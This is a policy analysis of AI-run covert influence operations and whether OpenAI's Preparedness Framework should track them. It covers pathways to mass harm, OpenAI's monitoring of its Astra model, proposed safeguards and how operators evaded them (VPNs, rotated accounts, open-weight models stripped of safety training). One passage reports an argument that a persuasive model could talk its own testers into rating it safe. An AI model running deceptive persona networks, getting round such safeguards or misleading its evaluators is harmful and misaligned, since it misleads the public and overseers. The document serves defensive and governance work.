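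In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, written for the research organisation Forethought, Linch (2026) says he thinks researchers understand AI's persuasive abilities much less well than its abilities in mathematics or cybersecurity. He counts attempts to reshape common knowledge as a form of persuasion. An influence operation might not change people's own views but still mislead them about what their neighbours think, which could discourage them from speaking up or make a politician misjudge the public. Most persuasion experiments ask participants only for their own opinion, so they would miss this effect.

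A better test would keep the arguments the same and vary how many apparently independent accounts made them. Weeks later, it would measure both what people believed and what they thought others believed. Neither Lee and Lee nor the large persuasion experiments did this.

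## Could an autonomous operation do catastrophic harm?

An autonomous influence operation could plausibly contribute to catastrophic harm, most likely by inciting violence where people are already close to fighting. But no covert persona network is known to have caused, by itself, deaths or losses on the scale that the Preparedness Framework requires. Whether the risk meets OpenAI's five criteria depends on the type of harm, and no single pathway to harm clearly meets all five.

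### Four pathways to mass harm

To cause mass harm through an election, agents would first have to build accounts that real voters follow. They would then have to change enough votes, or keep enough people from voting, to reverse the result. Finally, the winner would have to cause severe harm, as OpenAI defines it, that the loser would not have caused.

A small effect can change the result of a close race. Suppose ten million people vote and the margin is 20,000. The result changes if 10,001 people switch sides, so an operation that reached a million voters would need to win over about 1% of them. If it reached only 80,000, roughly the following of the Iranian accounts exposed in September 2026, it would need to win over 12.5%. A passing post almost certainly can't persuade that large a share, though a long conversation can in an experiment.

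Under OpenAI's definition, the weakest step in the argument is from an election result to deaths, because an elected government makes its own decisions. The historical evidence that influence campaigns change votes is also weak. Researchers found no detectable effect of Russia's 2016 Twitter campaign on voting. Romania's Constitutional Court annulled a presidential election in December 2024 after intelligence agencies described a coordinated TikTok campaign for Călin Georgescu, the first-round winner, but nobody has established how many votes the campaign changed.

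In October 2026 a Russia-linked video falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate in Texas, of misconduct. Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated the falsehoods, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. An operation depends less on its own accounts to reach people if chatbots repeat its claims.

An operation might also attack confidence in the count instead of trying to change votes. Schroeder and colleagues describe how agents could spread doubts about electoral commissions and courts until postponing an election, or rejecting a certified result, seemed acceptable. They present this as an extreme case, and it also requires politicians willing to take either step.

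Incitement is more directly connected to deaths. Agents pose as members of an ethnic, religious or regional group, gain its trust, and circulate stories of betrayal or atrocity. Real members repeat the stories, hostility starts to seem normal, and people with weapons act on it.

*Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, 2026) considers how this might happen in Mali and Ethiopia. In one survey of Malian journalists and media workers, about 68% worried about censorship or censored themselves, so a rumour can gain credibility before anyone checks it. Ethiopia's government already organises a "media army" and paid activists and influencers, and AI agents could make this work cheaper.

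The study describes a possible future scenario and does not document violence that AI has caused. Only about 36% of people in the UN telecommunication agency's Africa region used the internet in 2025, which limits how many an operation could reach directly. False claims may still reach people who are offline, because journalists, officials and religious leaders are online and could pass a claim on without the clues that might expose it. Online corrections may never reach the same people. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues also expect humans to stay involved, since models handle many African languages unevenly and people have to supply local credibility.

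The link between hostile talk and organised killing is the weakest, though there is evidence that mass media can contribute to such killing. In 2014 the economist David Yanagizawa-Drott compared Rwandan villages with good and poor reception of RTLM, a radio station that encouraged the killing of Tutsis in 1994. He attributed about 10% of participation in the genocide to its broadcasts. Other scholars think the station mattered less. RTLM also broadcast openly and had powerful backers, so it was very different from a network of fake people.

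Myanmar is a closer match. Members of the military ran Facebook pages disguised as fan pages for entertainers and used them to spread hatred of the Rohingya, a Muslim minority. UN investigators called 10,000 deaths a conservative estimate for the 2017 massacres. But soldiers did much of the killing, and the army had its own reasons for attacking. Nobody has measured how many deaths the covert pages added.

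A panic could do harm within hours. Agents could invent a bank failure or a poisoned vaccine and use hundreds of accounts that seem to confirm it independently, leading people to withdraw their money or refuse treatment before anyone can correct the story. In markets, the most doubtful step is whether the damage would last. In April 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and falsely reported explosions at the White House. That one trusted account was enough, without a network of invented ones, to cut the value of US shares by about $136 billion, but they recovered within minutes.

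False beliefs about health can do permanent damage. Hundreds of Iranians died in early 2020 after drinking methanol, amid a rumour that alcohol protected against COVID-19, but no influence operation is known to have started the rumour. Reuters reported in 2024 that the US military had used fake accounts to discredit China's COVID-19 vaccine in the Philippines. Nobody knows how many people refused a vaccine because of that operation. Meeyoung Cha, who worked on the 2025 swarm paper, saw misinformation cross borders as fast as the virus. She warns in the Max Planck Society's *AI “swarms” could quietly threaten democracy* that swarms could make the threat more dangerous.

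The slowest pathway is synthetic consensus, the false impression that "everyone is saying this". Agents post the same claim in largely separate communities, word it differently in each, and like one another's posts. Because the accounts seem independent, people treat their agreement as evidence and repeat the claim. Journalists and politicians may then mistake it for public opinion. Programs that collect training data for language models also copy the claim, so later chatbots may repeat it.

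Schroeder and colleagues worry about independence because a group's average judgement is accurate only if its members make different mistakes. If each person's estimate has a typical error of σ, and any two people's errors have a correlation of ρ, the average of n estimates has a typical error of σ√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n). If 100 people are each off by about 10 points and their errors are independent, the average is off by about 1 point. If a campaign gives them a shared source of error that raises ρ to 0.25, the average is off by about 5 points, and asking more people barely helps. These invented figures illustrate how a group's judgement can get much worse even if no individual's does.

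The best measurement of a real campaign of this sort is of what people talk about. Researchers at Clemson University followed 11 invented stories about Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, that a Russian campaign called Storm-1516 spread on X. In one, his wife had bought a million dollars' worth of Cartier jewellery. Nobody had mentioned Cartier and Zelenskyy together before, so the researchers could count the posts that mentioned both and compare that count with all posts about him.

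In an interview published as *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026), Darren Linvill, one of the researchers, said that each story accounted for an average of about 8% of the conversation about Zelenskyy in the following week. He argued that changing the conversation can be as powerful as changing minds, because policymakers may take that conversation for what the public believes.

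An 8% share doesn't show that anyone believed the stories, and some of the posts may have mocked or corrected them. The researchers also chose well-documented stories, which may have spread further than most. Storm-1516 usually placed them through influencers who already had audiences, so the figure is a poor guide to what autonomous agents could achieve.

The later step from a distorted conversation to mass deaths or huge financial losses is the weakest part of this pathway, because nobody has traced one to the other. *Astra* (2026), a taxonomy of AI risks in India unrelated to OpenAI's model, leaves out an "irreversible information apocalypse" on the grounds that such risks are currently speculative in India.

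### The five criteria applied

The first criterion, plausibility, sets a low bar, and incitement probably meets it. Agents already open and coordinate accounts, and propaganda has probably contributed to mass killing before, so there is a causal path to severe harm. A sceptic can reply that one can describe a path to almost anything. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues saw no clear evidence in October 2026 that fully autonomous swarms were running influence operations at scale. The campaigns US officials had described a month earlier were highly automated but crude, and fell well short of the adaptive networks in these scenarios.

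It is much harder to argue that the risk is measurable. Testers can count active personas, and Olejnik and colleagues can record how simulated citizens' attitudes change, but neither measurement closely tracks the risk of a riot.

A supporter could answer that OpenAI already relies on indirect measures for biological weapons. Its tests cover five stages of making a weapon, from the idea to the release, without anyone making one, and testers could examine the stages of an influence operation in the same way. But those results would be a weaker guide to the harm that follows, because scientists know roughly what a dangerous pathogen does once released, while nobody can predict what 1,000 fake accounts will do to a tense city.

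One plausible threat model is enough to meet the severity criterion. If covert agents raised a conflict's death toll from 30,000 to 33,000, the 3,000 additional deaths would meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm. However, in every pathway to such harm, an army, a government or a frightened public would have to do most of the damage. Someone also has to release a biological weapon, but a contagious pathogen then spreads without anyone's cooperation. OpenAI gives no rule for how much of a shared harm to attribute to the model.

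Whether the risk is net new depends on what agents add to what offices of paid posters could already do in 2021. Agents add variety. *The Regulatory Vacuum in AI-Amplified Influence Operations* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) notes that repetitive patterns exposed older account farms. *AI bot swarms threaten to undermine democracy*, by Marcus, Schroeder and Kunst, compares a swarm to "a coordinated social organism" and older botnets to a megaphone.

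Agents also add speed and scale. *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns* (Frenkel, Tan and Volz, 2026) cites officials and researchers who said the operators had gone beyond what people could easily achieve. In 2025, Paul Nakasone, a former head of the US National Security Agency, told reporters he was seeing unprecedented speed and scale, according to Axios. OpenAI's criterion also covers cost and the type of actor, so it matters that a militia or a small firm might now run an operation that used to require paid staff.

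But governments and armies are the actors best placed to cause mass harm, and they could already afford staff in 2021. Myanmar's military ran its campaign without language models. In the invented fuel-tax campaign, paid posters cost slightly less than the agent. OpenAI's wording also concerns the harmful outcome rather than the posts. Agents have made it easier to run thousands of accounts, but nobody has shown that this lets anyone cause a massacre or steal an election if they couldn't before. The argument is therefore stronger for small armed groups than for states.

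To meet the last criterion, a harm must be either instantaneous or irremediable. Communal violence is both, since people feel it at once and deaths are permanent. An election is harder to classify. Romania voted again in May 2025, and voters elsewhere can often remove a government after a few years. But a later vote can't undo a war that the government started, and a winner who captures the courts and the electoral commission may never face a fair vote.

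Trust erodes too slowly for the harm to be instantaneous, so anyone arguing for including lost trust would have to show that it can't be restored. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues suggest that once trust is lost, even accurate information may not restore an institution's legitimacy, but they propose this only as a possible mechanism and don't measure it. OpenAI included AI self-improvement as a "potentially irremediable" risk, and applying that fairly lenient standard to lost trust would strengthen the case for including it.

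A tracked risk has to meet all five criteria. Incitement fits the severity and irreversibility criteria well but the measurement criterion poorly, and whether it is a new risk depends on the actor. Synthetic consensus gains the most from agents, because it needs many varied and persistent voices, but it is slow and has no established link to deaths. OpenAI can therefore defend leaving autonomous operations out of its tracked categories, but leaving them out of the Research Categories is harder to defend, because a capability there needs only the potential to cause or contribute to severe harm.

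### The case for leaving influence out

Critics of a new threshold can point out that the measured effects of persuasion are small outside paid conversations. If eight weeks of hidden persuasion barely changes opinions on basic income, a fake account seems unlikely to talk a peaceful person into murder.

Opponents and domestic parties also run influence operations, and democracies are interested in the same tools. CSIS's *Channeling Augustus* discusses how the United States might use AI agents for information operations. If both sides in an election have similar agents, their efforts may largely cancel out, as rival advertisements often do.

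Audiences also adapt. Schroeder and colleagues themselves report growing scepticism towards unverified content, and think people may move to smaller communities or rely more on verified news outlets. Social media companies also have a commercial reason to act, since users may leave if they find themselves talking mostly to machines.

Catastrophic harm is very hard to trace to a particular influence operation. In Mali, the state, Tuareg-led movements, the jihadist group JNIM, foreign governments and contractors were spreading rival accounts of the war before advanced AI agents existed. If a massacre followed an AI campaign, an investigator could hardly separate the agents' contribution from everyone else's. A developer would also struggle to learn whether its safeguards had prevented any harm.

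Finally, a framework that covers diffuse harms may lose its focus. Meta made this argument for its own framework, saying it wanted to concentrate on the most urgent catastrophes instead of "spreading efforts across a wide range of theoretical risks" (quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, 2025). A developer that includes influence operations because they might erode trust seems to have little reason to exclude polarisation, loneliness or bad journalism. Testers and safety staff have limited time, and work on fake accounts leaves them less of it for pathogens.

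### Replies to the critics

A small average effect can hide a large effect on a few people, and violence may need only a few. A survey of ordinary voters would miss a campaign that pushed 200 armed men to act. Schroeder and colleagues point out that agents could work at the edges of a social network, where mobilisation often begins. These points answer the objection in principle, but there are no experiments on incitement comparable to those on opinion, and researchers could not ethically run a realistic one.

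Rival operations may cancel out when each side wants votes, but their effects add up when each side spreads fear of the other. If both fake public opinion, politicians know even less about what the public thinks. Schroeder and colleagues also doubt that honest campaigners could counter a swarm with one of their own, because honest campaigners can't use deception or impersonation, and social media rewards outrage over careful argument.

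Adaptation also causes harm. Users who distrust strangers may listen mainly to celebrities and established politicians, so ordinary people lose their audience. Others retreat into private groups where they meet fewer opponents, or accuse real people of being bots. Some operators might welcome exposure because it makes everybody more suspicious. Most of these harms are far less severe than thousands of deaths.

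The Clemson study partly addresses how to trace causes. The false stories contained distinctive words, so the researchers could estimate how much of a conversation the operation had created without knowing who believed the stories. This method works for talk about Cartier, but it would work less well for a campaign that amplified existing grievances in the words people already used, as an operation in Mali probably would.

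A developer could add one narrowly defined capability to its framework without having to cover every social harm. Microsoft's February 2026 framework lists thresholds in only five areas, including harmful manipulation.

### Will the harm stay reversible?

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects to the way OpenAI thinks about persuasion in general. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, written soon after the 2025 revision, he could find only one technical ground for excluding persuasion, the requirement that harm be instantaneous or irremediable. He accepts part of this reasoning, agreeing that if society can deal with a harm after it starts, that is a good reason to leave it out.

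Mowshowitz objects that people can reverse a bad decision only if they see that it was bad, and a sufficiently persuasive model could convince them otherwise. A harm might then be reversible in theory, but nobody would want to reverse it. The model could also convince its testers that it wasn't dangerously persuasive, and perhaps convince other AI systems too. Mowshowitz thinks this problem would begin well below the old Critical level, at which a model could get almost anyone to act against their own interest. He expects persuasion to stop being the mundane, reversible problem that OpenAI treats it as.

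Current evidence partly supports OpenAI, since most of the effect of a persuasive conversation fades within months. But Mowshowitz's claim is about future models. A framework meant to prepare for dangerous capabilities has to cover them before they arrive, and OpenAI itself described a Critical level of persuasion in 2023.

The argument supports a persuasiveness threshold better than an autonomy-based one. A thousand unpersuasive personas would not stop people from wanting to undo the damage. They could make that desire harder to notice, since a government that judges public opinion from social media might see contentment where there was anger. But platforms could remove the network once they found it, which would be easier than undoing a conviction that a highly persuasive model had planted.

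### Deaths, dollars and democracy

A different objection is that OpenAI set the wrong bar for severity. Suppose an operation helps a president abolish elections permanently, with no bloodshed and little economic damage. Many people would call that a catastrophe, but it isn't severe harm under the Preparedness Framework, which measures severity by casualties and economic damage.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) puts political harm on the same severity scale as deaths and financial losses. In late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 AI risks over three rounds, in which they could read one another's reasons and revise their ratings. The top level of the scale includes the collapse of democracy worldwide.

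| Source | Deaths or injuries | Financial loss | Political harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparedness Framework | Thousands of people killed or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars | Counts only if it leads to such deaths, injuries or losses |
| Frontier Governance Framework | More than 50 deaths from a single incident | More than $1 billion from a single incident | Appears in the definition of harmful manipulation, with no measure |
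| EU Code of Practice | No minimum | No minimum | Includes damage to democratic processes and fundamental rights |
| Saeri and colleagues, "catastrophic" level | More than 1 million deaths | More than $100 billion | Global democratic collapse or lasting authoritarian rule |

The same event can therefore count as severe under one document and not under another. A riot that killed 60 people after an influence campaign would exceed the figure in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework but fall far below the one in its Preparedness Framework. Manipulation of a national election could count under the EU's Code even if no one died. OpenAI acknowledges that its two frameworks may define catastrophic risk differently, because it wrote one to satisfy regulators and uses the other for its own approach to the most serious risks.

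OpenAI has a reasonable defence of the higher bar. It wants to give the gravest risks attention in proportion to their size, and it deals with many lesser harms through its other safety work. People with different politics can also agree on whether something terrible has happened if harm is measured in deaths and dollars. If OpenAI counted damage to democracy, its staff would have to decide whether an election result was damage or just a result they disliked. It could reduce this problem by counting only measurable events, such as a cancelled election, but it would then miss gradual democratic decline.

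The experts placed false information among the five risks with the highest expected severity over the next five years, assuming no new safeguards. With practical safeguards, they still gave five risks more than a 10% chance of catastrophe, but false information was not one of them. These figures are opinions, and false information is not the same risk as a covert operation. Saeri and colleagues also warn that the parts of their scale may not be equivalent in severity, since lasting authoritarian rule might be closer to 100 million deaths than to 1 million.

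Even if OpenAI lowered the bar or added political harm to it, it would still need evidence that an autonomous operation could decide an election or help a government abolish elections. That evidence is currently weaker than the evidence that propaganda can contribute to killing.

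## What would an autonomy threshold achieve if adopted?

If OpenAI adopted an autonomy-based threshold, it would have to test whether each new model could run a persona network and put sufficient safeguards in place before releasing any model that crossed the threshold. Covert operators would find OpenAI's models harder to use. But the threshold would not have stopped the campaigns reported in September 2026, because their operators used open-weight models from other developers.

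### What OpenAI did about Astra

OpenAI's handling of Astra's hacking ability is the best available guide to what crossing an autonomy threshold would trigger. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold. It had concluded this the night before, after a few days of internal tests and expert assessments, and acted without waiting for proof.

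OpenAI moved Astra into isolated test environments, restricted its access to networks and tools, and better protected its parameters. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new security standard. It also began monitoring everything Astra did as an agent inside the company, and said government agencies and AI safety organisations would test the model.

By 18 August OpenAI had described the monitoring in more detail. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. Staff are expected to pause the work if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert of the most serious kind is false. OpenAI estimated that monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models.

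On 1 September OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating and said Astra would refuse a wider range of cyber requests from accounts it considered higher risk. The testers with full access included the US government and companies that protect critical infrastructure, according to Fortune (2026), though OpenAI did not name the companies. Two days later, and 27 days after the first warning, OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that a limited set of organisations would get it first, then paying users and outside developers in the following days.

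OpenAI paused some training for two weeks because of the break-in at Hugging Face, not because of the threshold, and Fortune linked the delay in Astra's release to that pause. The possible Critical rating more clearly led OpenAI to monitor all of Astra's work with tools and apply the strictest security to it.

OpenAI also had to work out much of its response as it went along. The blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out in 2025 that the company had not specified what it would do when a model reached Critical. An influence threshold with equally vague consequences would still force OpenAI to make a decision, but outsiders could not check that decision against a plan.

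If OpenAI set the influence threshold at High, it would need safeguards only before release. It should still isolate its tests, because agents in a cyber test reached Hugging Face's real systems. An agent told to run a simulated persona network could do similar harm if it reached the real Facebook.

### Four possible safeguards

METR's template for cyberattacks, together with OpenAI's measures for Astra, suggests four safeguards that a developer could adapt to influence operations.

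*Identity checks for bulk agent use.* METR would have developers verify a customer's identity before offering advanced cyber capabilities, and send unverified customers' requests to a weaker model. For influence operations, developers could require the same check for anyone whose agents manage more than, say, 20 social media accounts. This would hinder operators who depend on anonymity, such as the person in Bangladesh who rotated through 29 Claude accounts to avoid limits and detection.

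Better-resourced operators could often get past the check. Anthropic blocks access from Iran, but Iranian state propagandists registered using VPNs and foreign phone numbers. In a hacking case, criminals used a stolen AI access key for about three weeks. A verified customer may therefore not be the person giving the instructions. The company behind the Malaysian election platform was a real business and might have passed even a strict check. Honest customers would face delays and give up some privacy, and an exiled journalist without valid papers might lose access.

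*Limits on account creation and mass posting.* A developer could stop its agents from opening social media accounts in bulk and cap how often they post. The hypothetical fuel-tax campaign needs 3,000 posts and replies a day. Under a cap of 100 a day per customer, the government would need 30 customer accounts, so the cap would work only if identity checks kept it from opening that many.

An operator could also ask the model only for text and leave the posting to ordinary software, as the Bangladeshi operator did. Other operators may not need to post much. *More sophistication, less slop*, Two Six Technologies' analysis of pro-Russian and pro-Chinese accounts on X between 2024 and 2026, describes operators who try to stand out from low-quality AI content and avoid bot detection. The cap would most hurt businesses whose traffic comes in bursts, such as an airline answering 10,000 stranded passengers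 during a storm.

*Monitoring for coordinated personas.* OpenAI already looks for influence operators among its users, but a threshold would require it to show, before releasing a model, that its monitoring was good enough. OpenAI could look for a customer whose agents maintain separate life stories for hundreds of fake personas and give them all the same political aim. This could catch operators who had passed an identity check.

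When one of Astra's monitors pauses a task in ChatGPT, OpenAI may ask the user to review the action before the model continues. This review helps if the model has done something the user didn't want, but a propagandist would approve the action. A monitor for influence operations would therefore have to stop the task or alert an investigator.

False alarms would be the biggest drawback after the computing power required. Suppose a million customers run agents in bulk, and 100 of them are running covert campaigns. A monitor that catches 90% of the campaigns and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else would flag 90 operators and 9,999 honest customers. More than 99% of the flagged customers would be innocent, so OpenAI would need further checks before banning anyone. Its investigators already use agents to discard most false alarms, but this involves examining more of what innocent customers write.

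*Outside review.* Independent evaluators could discover that a developer had used a weak test or misread the results, though they would not stop an operator directly. METR's template gives them access to the most capable version of the model, its reasoning, and a version with few safeguards. The review would delay release and require the developer to trust more people with a dangerous version. Governments are awkward reviewers here because some run influence operations. Schroeder and colleagues also note that domestic political elites are often among the most prolific sources of misleading information.

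### Legitimate uses that the safeguards would catch

Many honest organisations use agents in ways that resemble a persona network. A marketing agency might run openly branded accounts for 60 restaurants, each with its own voice. A bank's customer service agents might use different first names, remember past conversations and answer on several platforms. Both could exceed a limit on bulk posting, although neither deceives anyone about who is speaking.

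Marketing is especially hard to separate from manipulation because the same kind of company may do both. In June 2025 OpenAI attributed a spam operation it had disrupted to a marketing company in the Philippines, according to an article carried by KPBS (2025).

A tenants' group might use an AI agent to help 500 members who speak little English write to their council. The letters would make the same demand and arrive in the same week, but the tenants are real and mean what they say. Schroeder and colleagues accept that genuine grassroots activity often comes in bursts and is hard to distinguish from malicious coordination.

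Researchers would run into the same safeguards. Olejnik tested his political personas on his own hardware, but on a hosted service the experiment would have looked much like producing propaganda. Schroeder and colleagues want defenders to simulate AI swarms to improve their detectors, and a safeguard that doesn't distinguish research from propaganda could block that work too.

Astra's users already face a version of this problem. OpenAI warned that its safeguards might mistakenly stop legitimate activity, including long agent tasks and work unrelated to cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). On 29 September, OpenAI (2026) updated Astra's system card with information about "dots", always-on agents that run on the model. As more ordinary customers run agents around the clock, persistence becomes a weaker sign of a covert operation.

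A developer could exempt customers it has vetted, as OpenAI does for some cyber defenders, but a covert operator might pass the vetting. The Malaysian platform posed as a tool against disinformation, and its operators sought a contract with the country's communications regulator. Winning it would have given them strong credentials for an exemption. A better test would be whether the accounts disclose who runs them, because a covert operator can't pass it without giving up the deception.

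### The open-weight objection

None of these measures would have affected the campaigns reported in September 2026. In most of them, the operators had turned off the built-in safeguards of their open-weight models. No company can shut down a model that runs on private hardware, as Kyle Chan of Brookings points out in ChinaTechNews' *Iran, China use AI to sway social apps* (2026), a reprint of the New York Times investigation.

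Removing a model's safeguards takes little expertise. NATO StratCom COE's *Beyond Spam Bots* examined a model deliberately stripped of its safety training, and attempts to make it produce misinformation succeeded 80% of the time. The removal method is publicly documented, and the centre concluded that current governance of open-source AI provides "no meaningful barrier" to it.

Olejnik argues that covert operators have good reason to avoid hosted models, whose providers could discover the operation, learn its targets and cut it off. Operators can avoid that risk by using small models like the ones he tested. He concludes that defenders should put less effort into restricting access to models and more into detecting and disrupting campaigns.

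Refusing to help may also fail to stop an operation that has other resources. In February 2026 OpenAI reported that Chinese law enforcement had apparently gone ahead with an operation against a prime minister without OpenAI's model. The wider effort involved at least hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and locally run models, especially Chinese ones.

Stricter safeguards could even make some campaigns harder to investigate. Axios' *OpenAI finds new Chinese influence campaigns using its tools* (2025) warned that operators might do more of their work with local models as these improved. OpenAI's investigators would then have less evidence to examine.

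The objection that people can misuse open-weight models also applies to hacking and biological weapons, but it matters more for influence operations because a fairly weak model is enough for a crude campaign. Operators who need only 1,000 clumsy personas can already use an open-weight model. Breaking out of a hardened browser takes far more skill, so restricting Astra keeps that ability from most attackers at least until an open-weight model can match it.

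### What a threshold could still do

A threshold can govern the release of a model's weights as well as access to a hosted model. METR's template sets a presumption against releasing the weights of models in its higher cyber tier and prohibits it for models in its chemical and biological tier. Under a similar rule for influence operations, a developer would have to test a model before publishing its weights. It should test the model with the safety training removed, since anyone who downloads the weights can remove that training.

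The rule would help only if the developers of strong open-weight models adopted it, and OpenAI cannot impose it on DeepSeek. Nobody can recall models that have already been released, so crude campaigns would remain possible. But the rule might keep operators from getting much better agents, such as ones that can earn a stranger's trust over several months.

A threshold could also give social media companies and governments early warning. If a closed model crosses it first, they learn what open-weight models may soon be able to do. METR similarly suggests, for its higher cyber tier, that developers tell government agencies about projected capabilities so the agencies can prepare.

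Events in 2026 suggest that such a warning could easily come too late. The Iranian accounts were active in the first half of the year, but in Anthropic's spring tests Mythos Preview could not effectively manage a persona network alone, so a full-autonomy threshold would have given no warning of that campaign. A labour-based threshold might have, because Claude was already choosing the actions of more than 100 personas in the commercial service that Anthropic exposed in 2025.

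A threshold would require OpenAI to run the tests and publish its findings with each frontier model, even if it never restricted a model. Outsiders could then track the ability over time and compare OpenAI's results with Anthropic's. Making autonomous influence operations a Research Category would provide part of this benefit without requiring OpenAI to hold back a release.

Many operators also still use hosted models despite the risk of exposure. Anthropic banned accounts belonging to Iranian state institutions and to people who worked for Russian state media. A threshold at a closed developer could make their work harder, but only if it covered the models they use. All the influence operations in Anthropic's September 2026 report used its Haiku, Sonnet or Opus models, not its more capable Fable and Mythos models. If only the most capable models had crossed the threshold, it would have had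 little effect on these operators.

### Alternatives to a threshold

Schroeder and colleagues propose several measures that do not depend on what an AI developer knows about its model. The table compares them with measures that do.

| Measure | Who would act | Could it affect campaigns on open-weight models? | Does it need a framework threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting coordinated accounts | Social media companies | Yes | No |
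| Provenance and proof of personhood | Social media companies and identity providers | Yes | No |
| Cutting income from fake engagement | Social media companies and advertisers | Yes, if the operator wants money | No |
| AI Influence Observatory | Researchers, charities and international bodies | Yes | No, though developers' test results would help |
| Extra safeguards for especially capable models | AI developers | No | Yes, or an equivalent rule |
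| Withholding the weights of a dangerous model | AI developers | Only for future models | Yes, or an equivalent rule |

Social media companies can look for coordinated accounts regardless of which model runs them. Major technology companies, US intelligence agencies and security experts traced the September campaigns this way, after the accounts had begun posting. Schroeder and colleagues suggest continuous scanning with public audits, and an optional "AI shield" that labels or hides posts likely to come from a swarm.

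The old signs of coordination are becoming less useful. The Regulatory Review cites research in which AI-generated election disinformation was indistinguishable from human journalism in more than half of the cases examined. Companies must therefore rely more on how accounts behave together, but operators will probably train their agents to imitate real grassroots movements. Schroeder and colleagues want to make swarms more expensive to run and more likely to be found, though they do not expect to catch every one.

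Social media companies also have mixed motives, because fake accounts inflate the engagement figures that bring in revenue. Schroeder and colleagues suggest making detection compulsory and removing companies that refuse from app stores or advertising markets. But they warn that a government could use a badly designed rule to punish platforms selectively.

None of this requires a framework threshold, although the tests for one could be useful. Defenders can't see how a real swarm makes decisions, so Schroeder and colleagues recommend studying simulated ones. A developer that tests its models on simulated campaigns could share the records with social media companies to help them improve their detectors.

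Provenance here means evidence of who or what is behind an account. Proof of personhood is a stricter version that shows an account belongs to a real person. Either could make it much harder to open hundreds of accounts, whatever model the operator uses. But millions of people online have no identification, biometric checks threaten privacy, and operators can hijack accounts that real people have verified. Requiring real names could endanger dissidents and whistleblowers.

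Schroeder and colleagues therefore suggest letting verified people post anonymously, re-verifying them periodically and perhaps charging a symbolic subscription. The fee alone would hardly deter a government. At $1 a month per account, the 600 personas in the fuel-tax example would cost $1,200 over two months, about 2% of what the government would spend on the agent and its operator. The payments might be more useful for giving investigators a trail to follow.

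Cutting the income from fake engagement would work best against commercial operators. Private sellers offer everything from inflated follower counts to complete influence operations, often cheaply. Social media companies could refuse to pay for content that swarms spread, give artificial engagement less weight in rankings, and publish audited figures on bot traffic. The Malaysian platform let users order artificial views, which would be worth less if they no longer made posts more prominent. A state that pays for propaganda to serve its own interests would lose little, though it might find fewer contractors to hire.

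The AI Influence Observatory would be a network of academic groups, non-governmental organisations and international institutions. It would standardise evidence about influence operations, combine technical data with journalism and whistleblowers' accounts, and give approved researchers a protected place to analyse the data. An impartial international body could investigate the most serious cross-border cases. The Observatory would not punish anyone itself, but regulators could use its verified reports to support penalties or sanctions.

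In October 2025 OpenAI reported that an operation Anthropic had exposed earlier that year was linked to the people behind "A2Z", which OpenAI had disrupted in 2024. OpenAI could make the connection because Anthropic had published enough detail. An observatory could make such connections routinely, and could include campaigns run with open-weight models if social media companies supplied the data.

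Schroeder and colleagues also want leading AI developers to submit their models to standardised persuasion "stress-tests". Like a threshold, this would require a commitment from the developers or a law. But a test of persuasion alone would not show whether a model can coordinate thousands of personas.
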